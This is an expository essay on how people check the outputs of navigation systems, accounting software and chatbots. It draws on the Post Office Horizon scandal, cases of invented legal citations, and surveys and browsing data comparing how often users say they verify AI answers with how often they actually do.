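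The OECD's *Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, collects press reports from February 2025. They describe navigation apps that led tourists and ride-share passengers into districts of Rio de Janeiro controlled by drug gangs, who shot and killed several of them. The entry's summary, which was written by software, treats the routes as errors or malfunctions. But a road through a favela can be open and quick, so the routing may have worked as designed and simply lacked information about the danger in the area. The entry lists 21 articles from three days, but many have almost the same headline and are probably versions of a single agency report, so the number of articles is a poor guide to the number of incidents.

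US courts have reached different conclusions about whether companies can be liable for accidents involving their maps or directions. In 1985, an appeals court held that the publisher Jeppesen could be liable for a defective product after a cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska while its crew was using one of Jeppesen's charts. In 2011, a court in Utah dismissed a claim against Google by a pedestrian who was hit by a car while following Google's walking directions along a busy road. The court ruled that Google owed her no duty of care. Two rulings on different legal issues can't settle the question, but the outcomes fit the difference in what the users could check, since a pedestrian can see the traffic and a pilot landing on instruments can't see the mountain.

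The harm from a wrong route often falls on people other than the driver. In September 2026, Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the app diverted drivers onto a single-track country road and that residents of three villages could not get out. A driver some distance away cannot see whether a main road is open. She would probably lose little by accepting the detour, so her own L in the checking rule is small, and it does not include the villagers' losses.

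### When the error is deliberate

Armed forces and others also interfere with satellite signals deliberately. *Jamming* drowns out the signal with noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. *Spoofing* uses imitation signals to make the receiver report a false position.

Both became common around the Persian Gulf after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 commercial ships had trouble that day, and that some appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. A different company counted 655 affected ships between the start of the war and 3 March, so the totals depend on the method. Aircraft have had similar trouble since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

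It is also uncertain who is responsible for the signals. The National describes Iran as the main instigator. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* thought the signals might also come from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which had an interest in confusing satellite-guided weapons.

According to The National, an expert told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026. That figure must include ships that were not passing through the strait, presumably those at anchor or elsewhere in the Gulf. The *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British naval office that monitors merchant shipping, implies about 21 transits a day between early June and early July. The transit count is approximate because it relies on ships' broadcast positions, which jamming and spoofing corrupt.

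Those broadcasts help ships avoid collisions. But if a ship broadcasts a position from a spoofed receiver, a nearby crew relying on the broadcast will see the same false position. To check it, they need to use their own radar or look for the ship themselves.

Past accuracy is a reasonable guide to p when faults occur at random, but a poor one when somebody can interfere with the signal deliberately and affect hundreds of ships in the same place at once. Merchant ships are not the target, so nobody has designed the false positions to fool their crews. A captain whose screen shows his ship at an airport knows that something is wrong. A false position two miles from the true one would be much harder to notice and could put the ship on a reef.

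Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has urged ships to be able to navigate without GPS, and shipping companies are retraining captains in basic navigation. This restores a check that does not depend on satellites, but manual methods cannot always replace them effectively. Asked at a hearing whether soldiers with maps and compasses would be efficient and effective, a former head of UK Space Command replied, "No, is the simple answer". An army brigade has about 3,000 systems that rely on satellites.

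### Better maps or more careful drivers

Witnesses to navigation accidents tend to ask why the driver didn't just look, but Lin and colleagues put more of the responsibility on designers. They suggest that map companies leave out roads until they have reliable data on the surface and clearance. They also suggest that routing software take account of the vehicle and the weather, so that it does not, for example, send an ordinary car down a dirt road after 20 cm of rain in a day. If a road and a railway are too close together for the receiver to distinguish, the device could prompt the driver to look outside and confirm which one the car is on. For complicated junctions, they propose photographs marked with arrows.

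They also want a mode for drivers away from home that gives simpler routes and blocks restaurant searches while the car is moving. They think a general instruction to pay attention, shown when the device starts up, does little good. General warnings about chatbots have also had poor results.

Most of these proposals would give drivers facts they cannot get by looking. The first, leaving doubtful roads off the map, would make the map useless to people who live on them. Showing those roads with a warning might be a better compromise.

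Schöning, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, now leads a project in Switzerland that gives drivers a larger role. The Swiss National Science Foundation article *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes the project's study of 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023 in which navigation systems disrupted traffic. Half were traffic jams, and a third involved heavy vehicles passing through, often on roads not built for them. Towns usually respond by closing a street or banning a turn, which tends to move the traffic to the next neighbourhood.

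The researchers suggest telling drivers more about each route and letting them choose. A lorry driver could then decide whether to go through a quiet residential area or spend ten more minutes in a jam. Unlike telling people to be careful, this gives them information they can act on. It is unclear whether many drivers would accept a longer journey for the sake of strangers.

The responsibility a driver can reasonably take depends on which part of the system fails. In the Swiss town of Herisau, drivers of cars and delivery vans looking for a residential street keep ending up on a steep gravel road closed to vehicles. There are signs they could read. The family in the outback would have needed to know how much rain had fallen further along the track and whether their car could cope with the mud. They could have turned round when the road got worse, or asked somebody local before setting out.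 But people do these things only if they already doubt the route, and drivers who have followed directions for years may also have a weaker sense of where they are.

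## Wrong figures and invented citations accepted in offices and courts

In an organisation, one person may rely on a machine's output while someone else suffers if it is wrong. This happened at the British Post Office, a state-owned company that introduced the Horizon accounting system in 1999. Horizon calculated how much money each branch should hold. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office made them make up any shortfall between the cash they had and Horizon's figure.

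### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

A fault in Horizon, the Post Office computer system built and run by Fujitsu, could create a false shortfall in a branch's accounts. It came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland, when a sub-postmaster was recording the transfer of £8,000 in cash to a small part-time branch. A screen failed to close, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the same money again. Horizon recorded four deliveries totalling £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 cases of the fault in 88 branches over five years.

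A careful sub-postmaster might notice the duplicate receipts that fault left, but other faults were invisible from the branch. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) begins with the *receipts and payments mismatch*, which affected about 60 branches in 2010. If a user pressed certain keys in a certain order while closing the accounts, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the Post Office's central records, so the branch appeared to balance when it did not.

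The list of faults is an appendix to the High Court's judgment in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), a claim brought by 555 sub-postmasters. According to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that Horizon was "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010. He thought it slightly more robust from 2010 to 2015, and better again from 2017.

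Sub-postmasters could count their cash and print recent transactions, but they could not see the central records, Fujitsu's list of known faults, or when Fujitsu's staff altered a branch's accounts remotely. The Post Office denied for years that such remote changes were possible.

Counting the cash could not show whether somebody had stolen money or Horizon's figure was wrong. The count would be £24,000 below Horizon's figure if somebody had stolen £24,000, but also if the figure was £24,000 too high. The Post Office's auditors made the same comparison when they visited a branch, so they could confirm a gap but not its cause.

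Jo Hamilton ran a village Post Office branch in Hampshire. A shortfall of about £2,000 in her accounts doubled while she followed instructions from the Post Office's helpline. She could not keep trading unless she declared that her accounts balanced, so she declared figures she knew were wrong. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

Horizon got most accounts right, which probably made the Post Office's confidence seem reasonable, but this didn't show how many of the few large shortfalls it reported were real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12,000 branches close their accounts every month, and that software faults and thefts each cause a large shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000. The software would be right 99.99% of the time, but each year it would report about 14 false shortfalls and about 14 real ones. An investigator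 who always believed the figure would accuse an innocent person half the time.

### Prosecutions and ignored warnings

UK courts convicted about 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015 based on data from the Post Office's Horizon system, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted, and thousands more covered apparent shortfalls with their own money. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, as the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports, and that at least 13 may have killed themselves.

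The Post Office secured more than 700 of the convictions itself, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. England and Wales allow private prosecutions, so the Post Office could act as investigator, alleged victim and prosecutor in the same case. Public prosecutors brought most of the other cases. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support.

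The rise in convictions should have been a warning. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports more than 900 from 1999 to 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, an increase from about eight a year to more than 50. The comparison is rough because the firm dates Horizon's first use to 1996, before the national introduction. Horizon may have been exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, or showing losses that had not happened. The Post Office could have used Fujitsu's fault records to investigate the second possibility.

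The Post Office's helpline told many sub-postmasters who called about problems with Horizon that nobody else had them. After a jury convicted Seema Misra in 2010, a Post Office lawyer hoped in an email that the verdict would keep others off the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". The Post Office was treating convictions as evidence that Horizon worked, although it had obtained them by assuming so. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known about faults and had not disclosed them in court. Convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of this advice until 2020.

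The Post Office also spent more than £100 million of public money resisting the sub-postmasters' claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Its lawyers wrote in an internal note on the draft judgment that it had "lost on virtually every point" (*Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment*, 2019, later released by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry). Williams concluded that executives knew or should have known that Horizon was unreliable, yet "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". In July 2026, the inquiry was still announcing only the first volume of his final report, which covers the human suffering and compensation.

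### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party using a computer-produced document as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate.

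The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. Parliament did so in 1999, and the present rule has applied since 2000. But if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. According to the Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had asked for the change in its response to the Law Commission's consultation. It began using Horizon's data to prosecute people in 2000, when the change took effect.

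Paul Marshall, a barrister quoted in the same article, argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them. The receipts and payments mismatch is a counterexample to the first assumption. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, objects that the Law Commission reasoned from simple breath-alcohol testing devices, which are a poor model for a national accounting network.

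Critics also point out that the person who has to question a system's reliability often has no access to the evidence. Sub-postmasters needed to show that Horizon might be faulty, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the fault records. Probable Futures, a research project, therefore wants to make prosecutors and software developers responsible for proving that a system is reliable.

The main argument for the presumption is that courts could not cope without it. The Ministry of Justice says that section 69, if Parliament brought it back, might now apply to everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages. Many prosecutions for fraud, rape and driving offences depend on such material, and proving that every device had worked could slow them down. In the press release that launched its review, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the ministry also blames the Post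 Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It argues that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court.

This argument has some merit, because section 69 was quite easy to satisfy. In 1993, the House of Lords accepted evidence from a store detective who knew how the shop's tills operated but was not a computer expert. A Fujitsu employee could presumably have given similar evidence about Horizon. But when a witness says that a system works, the defence can ask about its fault records, and it has more reason to demand those records if the prosecution must prove that the system was working. Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters from conviction, but it would have given them a way to begin challenging the Horizon evidence.

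### Where reform stands

The ministry asked for views between January and April 2025. It suggested changing the rule only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out material that a device captures, such as photographs and messages. It put breathalyser readouts in the second group, which is odd because a breathalyser calculates its figure from a sensor. A better reason to leave them out would be that the government approves evidential breathalysers before the police can use them.

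In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back, according to Parliament's official record, Hansard (*Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported her in *Victims and Courts Bill*. In March, she offered a version that would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The second condition looks like a weakness, because a judge in 2005 who knew nothing of Horizon's faults might well have thought that nobody could reasonably challenge its evidence.

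According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. He also described a letter in which she had set out other countries' stricter requirements. France expects proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols. He said criminal justice in those countries had "not ground to a halt". Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment.

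The presumption was still in place in early October 2026. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 12 June contain no item on computer evidence, but they record the committee's view that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so the same reasoning may mean that new rules could make prosecutors disclose more about a system but could not abolish the presumption. In September, the ministry was still promising to publish a summary of the responses to its consultation "in due course".

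### Citations that did not exist

Lawyers have submitted court filings that cite cases made up by chatbots, although anyone with a legal database can check a citation. This kind of chatbot error is usually called a *hallucination*.

The first widely reported example was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York. Roberto Mata was suing an airline over a knee injury that he blamed on a serving cart. In March 2023, his lawyers filed a document with citations that one of them, Steven Schwartz, had obtained from the chatbot ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers could not find several of the cases, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed extracts that ChatGPT had also written, and six of the decisions turned out not to exist.

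Schwartz had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. The check had the same source as the error, as it did on the *Royal Majesty*, where the officers filled in the chart from the faulty GPS receiver. Schwartz testified that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases. The judge, Kevin Castel, fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he objected that the lawyers had not checked the cases and had kept defending them after others raised questions.

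The software developer Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls thinking in 2023 that the publicity would make lawyers and other professionals more careful. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has since been collecting court decisions that involve invented material. The number in his database has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2025 | 129 | The Decoder |
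| July 2025 | 206 | NPR |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill AI |

The counts come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, NPR (2025), the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Vaquill AI (2026). Vaquill AI, a company blog, puts the number of American cases at 1,492. The database grew by about four cases a day between July 2025 and June 2026, and by about five a day after that.

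These figures do not give a rate of error, because nobody knows how many court filings contain chatbot-written material. More people are using chatbots, and judges and opponents are now looking for invented cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes, with a few exceptions, only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party, whether a lawyer or someone representing themselves, relied on hallucinated material. It omits invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge mentioned them. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more".

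### The check that courts now require

Judges have become less willing to accept Schwartz's excuse. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The judge wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite their invented citations because they are right on the merits.

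Whoever signs a court filing must check its citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a 2026 American state court rule that requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". In England, the High Court said in June 2025 that lawyers have a professional duty to check AI research against authoritative sources. In one of the cases before it, a solicitor had relied on research that his own client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

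The American rule requires lawyers to check that a case exists, which takes a minute or two, and that it supports their argument, which means reading it. The second check matters because specialist legal research tools, which search real documents before answering, also make mistakes. The law library cites a 2025 article in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates include false descriptions of real cases as well as invented ones. The tests used products from 2024, and current ones may do better.

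### A refunded report

In 2025, the Australian arm of the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report had cost the Australian government about A$440,000 and reviewed a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model for part of the work.

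Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors after reading that a colleague had written a book he had never heard of. A reader who did not know the colleague's work could have looked up the title, but would have needed a reason to do so. The government said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, but in places the corrected version replaced one invented reference with several real ones. Rudge suspected that the original claims in those places had not rested on any particular source.

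### Who could check and who paid

Looking up a case citation takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if very few citations are invented. Lawyers who skip the check are probably not weighing the effort against the risk at all. An invented case has a plausible name, a court and a date, so it looks as if someone has already checked it.

Sanctions make sense here because they fall on a person who could have prevented the error, but they don't repay everyone else. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that invented citations waste the time and money of the court and the other side, AFP reports. But the other side can at least look up the citation, and has a good reason to do so.

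Sub-postmasters had an even better reason to check, since they could lose their savings, their homes or their freedom. In the checking rule, L was very large, but d was close to zero for a hidden fault, so more care would not have helped them. The Post Office and Fujitsu had the records needed to find such faults, but the sub-postmasters bore most of the loss. The Post Office even gained money when a sub-postmaster paid a false shortfall. Making the prosecution prove that a system works would give the party with the records a reason to look at them. This is the best argument against the presumption, at least for a complicated system that one side controls.

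Both kinds of case became known only because somebody found the error, so they don't show how often organisations accept wrong outputs. Invented citations are easier to study because court filings usually survive, and a researcher could look up every citation in a random sample of them. Many of Horizon's early records are gone. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions together without examining the accounts behind each one, and the government accepted that this might clear some people who had taken money.

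Older errors may be even harder to find. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which came on floppy disks and ran on separate computers. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that when he first raised complaints about Capture, the Post Office said it had no information on the system. According to Hansard, he believed there were fewer than 30 Capture convictions to review. The first was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

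## How often people say they check and how often they do

Everyday checking seldom leaves a record, so researchers either ask people whether they check or log what they click on. The two methods give very different results. In one survey of chatbot users, 38% said they always verify the information they get. In browsing records from March 2025, people clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to results pages that had one.

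### What users of AI report

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people online in December 2024 and January 2025, most of them in Germany or Switzerland. Five had never used a chatbot. Of the other 187, 38% said they always checked chatbot outputs, 51% said they checked selectively, and 11% said they never checked.

A quarter of the users said that whether they checked depended on what could go wrong. One checked if the answer was for a university essay, while others did not check simple facts and general knowledge. Some checked only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear. One participant was more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a large impact, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they knew too little to judge it. That is close to the checking rule, since it means checking more when L is large and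 p looks high. People who know the subject can also compare the answer with what they know, which takes almost no effort.

Only 3% explained why they did not check. One of them thought ChatGPT was "reputable", and another trusted that its information came from valid Google sources.

The 38% is probably too high for chatbot users in general. Ryser and colleagues recruited people through their university's channels, LinkedIn and email. Their questionnaire also included an example of a hallucination, which may have made checking seem like the right answer. Some people who said they always verified also admitted that they relied uncritically on the chatbot's summaries.

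*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating the information. This figure combines the 24% who said they had done so only "rarely" with the 42% who had done so at least sometimes. The remaining 34% said they never had. Ryser and colleagues cite this result as showing that 66% of employees trust outputs without checking them, which goes too far, because the 66% would include a worker who checked carefully all year but let one answer through.

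Employees with AI training were more likely than other employees to report using AI complacently or inappropriately (63% compared with 46%), but also more likely to say they regularly engaged with AI critically (53% compared with 40%). The differences remained after Gillespie and colleagues controlled for how often people used AI. Training may make people more aware of their own lapses, or it may lead them to use AI for more kinds of work, but the survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

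Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, asked 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria whether they ever verified outputs. Among those who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they did, compared with 80.8% of the others. These figures are high partly because they include people who check only occasionally.

### Programmers

Programmers have better ways to check an output than most people because they can run the code. The 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, drew about 30,900 responses between June and August. @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that nearly half said they trust AI when they can verify its work, and 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions. Our World in Data points out that people who use the site often are more likely to see the survey, so the respondents are not a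 random sample of programmers.

In 2026, Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, reported a survey of more than 1,100 programmers about AI-generated code. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 96% did not fully trust the code to work correctly, but only 48% always verified it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Sonar benefits if companies worry about this gap. The other 52% would include a programmer who checks nine changes out of ten, so the gap is less striking than it looks. Still, it resembles the result of Skitka's flight task, in which students doubted the aid and relied on it anyway. One reason may be the effort involved, since 38% found AI-generated code more work to review than code written by people.

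The surveys agree better than their headlines suggest, as long as the questions are kept apart:

| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues | Always verify outputs | 38% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Never relied on output without evaluating it | 34% |
| Sonar, in @IT | Always verify code before committing it | 48% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Verify always or selectively | 89% |
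| Oyemike and colleagues | Verify outputs at all | 81% to 92%, depending on the group |

Between a third and a half of people say they always check, and more than four in five say they check at least sometimes.

### Confidence in the AI

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked about particular pieces of work instead of general habits. They surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of that use. The participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the examples, or 59%.

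People in the survey were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do a task, and more likely to report it when they were more confident in their own ability to do it. A worker may feel confident in the AI because it has handled that task well many times, in which case less scrutiny makes sense. The survey did not test whether the outputs were right, so its results don't show whether people's confidence was justified.

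"Critical thinking" was also broader than checking, since it included setting a goal and rewording a request. Before people answered, the researchers gave them examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of code, to help them recognise it in their own work. The examples probably reminded people of real checks they would have forgotten, but may also have encouraged them to claim a few they had not made.

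In their written answers, 114 of the 319 people described comparing an output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited. Others may have done the same without mentioning it.

### What people click on

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary. The table shows what they did next.

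| Next action | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

After the remaining 65% or so of visits to pages with a summary, people searched Google again or went to some other site.

The summaries may not have caused the drop from 15% to 8%, because the searches that produced them differed from those that didn't. Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Somebody who types just the name of a shop probably wants its website and will click on it with or without a summary.

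The 1% may be slightly too low. Pew collected the summaries by running the same searches again in April, when some could have changed from what people originally saw. It also matched clicks to at most the first three sources in each summary. Neither problem is likely to bring the figure close to 38%.

A small laboratory study found more clicking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The researchers did not mention the references in the answers, but recorded how often the students hovered over them or opened them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

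It is unclear whether these are percentages of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so 12% of references would mean the students opened about one per answer, which is quite diligent. If the figure is 12% of answers, they rarely opened any, even though their task was to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania interpret it the second way and describe the students as accepting answers that seemed plausible. With only 12 students, the study is weak evidence about ordinary users under either interpretation.

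### Why the two kinds of record disagree

The surveys mostly count people, while the browsing records count visits. Someone who checks only the one answer in a hundred that matters can truthfully say she verifies selectively, but her checks will hardly show up in Pew's figures. This difference cannot explain the answers of people who say they *always* verify. If 38% of people did, and everyone used AI equally often, people would check at least 38% of outputs.

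Some of the difference must come from the situations. Ryser and colleagues asked about a chatbot that people had chosen to use, while Google puts its summaries above results that people were looking for anyway. Many search answers also aren't worth checking. If opening a source takes 20 seconds and the user values her time at $18 an hour, the check costs her 10 cents. If the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and the check would always catch the error, checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost her more than $2, which a wrong release date for a film would not.

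People can also check an answer without clicking on a cited source, by comparing it with what they already know, running the code, opening an ordinary search result or searching again. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, three in four programmers said they would ask a person for help if they did not trust an AI's answer, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. In Lee's survey, about five times as many people described consulting outside sources as described checking the cited ones. If that ratio held for Google's summaries, where people click a source in 1% of visits, they would make some outside check in roughly 6%. The ratio comes from a different setting, so the 6% is only a guess, but it suggests that counting clicks misses most checking and that, even after a generous correction, a large gap remains between how often people say they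 check and how often they do.

The rest of the gap probably comes from people exaggerating how often they check. Gillespie and colleagues think that even their anonymous survey may understate complacent use, because people prefer answers that make them look good. People can also misremember, as did the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that had not been there. In the browser-extension experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 32% of participants opened no ordinary web page for any question, nearly three times the 11% in Ryser's survey who said they never verify.

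So 38% overstates how many people check everything, and 1% understates how many outputs people check. Neither source reports how often people check the outputs that are worth checking, which is the figure that would matter most. To measure that, researchers would need to know what each person was going to do with the answer.

### Checking when an answer looks wrong

Many people say they check an answer when it looks wrong. How well this works depends on what share of errors look wrong to them. If that share is v, and checking detects a share d of those errors, they catch v × d of all errors. A better check can't make up for a low v, because they never check the errors that look right.

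Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that right answers never look wrong. If 80% of the errors look wrong, 10 errors remain among the 960 answers that look right, so p for those answers is about 1%. If only 10% of the errors look wrong, 45 remain among 995, and p is still about 4.5%. Looking right is therefore good evidence that an answer is right in the first case, but almost none in the second.

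The rule therefore works for the rigged calculator that made a grandmother 114 years old, but not for a fluent answer with a plausible false date. Chatbots often make the second kind of error. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 66% of programmers in the 2025 survey complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". For a programmer, v may still be fairly high, because code that looks right can crash when it runs, whereas a false statement about history or medicine produces no such visible failure.

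Links can make false answers look more credible. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) warns that citations can create an illusion of evidence, because the cited pages often do not support the claims. In Ryser's survey, one in five respondents suggested that chatbots should cite sources consistently, and in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey 78.7% called attribution important or very important when judging an AI's code or technical answers. But a link can reassure readers who do not open it, even though the only evidence it has given them is the name of a website.

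The rule also works worst for people who know little about a subject, because they have more reason to check an answer but are less likely to notice that anything is wrong with it. People who follow the rule will find it hard to learn that it is failing. They check only suspicious answers, so the errors they find will suggest to them that errors usually look wrong. Of the people in Ryser's survey who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, but the survey could not count the hallucinations they had missed. One participant said that he or she had not noticed any but could not rule out being affected.

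Some of Ryser's participants decided whether to check an answer by what it was for. This is safer than deciding by how well the answer is written, because the user knows the stakes before she reads it and fluent writing does not change them. She can also check a few answers at random, including ones that look right. If 5% of the answers that look right are wrong, a random sample of 20 of them has about a 64% chance of including at least one error, though she will find it only if her check can detect it.

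### Calculators and navigation systems

None of these surveys and browsing studies measured how often people check a calculator or a navigation system, so they provide no everyday rate to compare with the figures for AI. News reports of accidents and experiments with planted errors cannot provide one either.

How often people actually check would be hard to measure. A calculator has no record of any estimate its user made in her head. A navigation app can record that a driver left the route, but not whether he did so because he saw that the road was closed or because he wanted petrol. If he checks the app's instruction against the road signs and they agree, the record will look the same as if he had not checked.

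## Whether using the device weakens the ability to check it

A person can check an output only with the skills she has, and a device may take over the work that maintains those skills. If it does, she catches a smaller share of its errors the longer she uses it.

As an invented example, suppose a machine is wrong once in 100 outputs, and a new user who checks all of them catches 90% of the errors. She misses an average of one error per 1,000 outputs. If her detection rate drops to 45% after some years, she misses between five and six, although the machine's error rate has not changed. The expected benefit of a check, p × d × L in the checking rule, also halves. Some checks are then no longer worth making, so she has a reason to check less, which gives her even less practice.

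People can lose many skills to a device and still be able to check its answers. Hardly anyone can work out a square root on paper any more, but anyone can check a calculator's square root by squaring it. Losing the sense of roughly how large an answer should be would be more serious, because people need it to notice a misplaced decimal point. So it matters which skill a study tested, and whether people had the device during the test.

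### Calculators in the classroom

In 1987, some American parents and teachers worried that children would depend so heavily on calculators that they would never really learn to add, subtract, multiply and divide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*.

Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, pooled 79 classroom studies that compared students who used calculators with students who learned the same material without them. The studies dated from 1969 to 1982 and mostly covered Grades 3 to 9. Hembree converted their results to a common scale, which gave him 529 measured effects on achievement and attitudes. He published the results with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986.

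He separated the tests that allowed calculators from those that did not. Only the tests without calculators show what students could do by themselves. On those tests, students of average ability who had used calculators in class did better than those who had not, both in plain exercises and in problem solving. Among students of high or low ability, those who had used calculators did neither better nor worse.

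The exception was Grade 4, when children are about nine or ten. Sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills in that grade. This may be because children of that age are often still practising multiplication and division on paper, but one bad result among so many grades could also be chance.

Calculators did this well when used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction", so the students were still learning to calculate by hand. Hembree's results are good evidence that adding a calculator to ordinary lessons does little harm, but they can't show what would happen if the calculator replaced those lessons. Hembree also found a positive but not statistically significant effect on estimation, the skill a calculator user most needs for checking.

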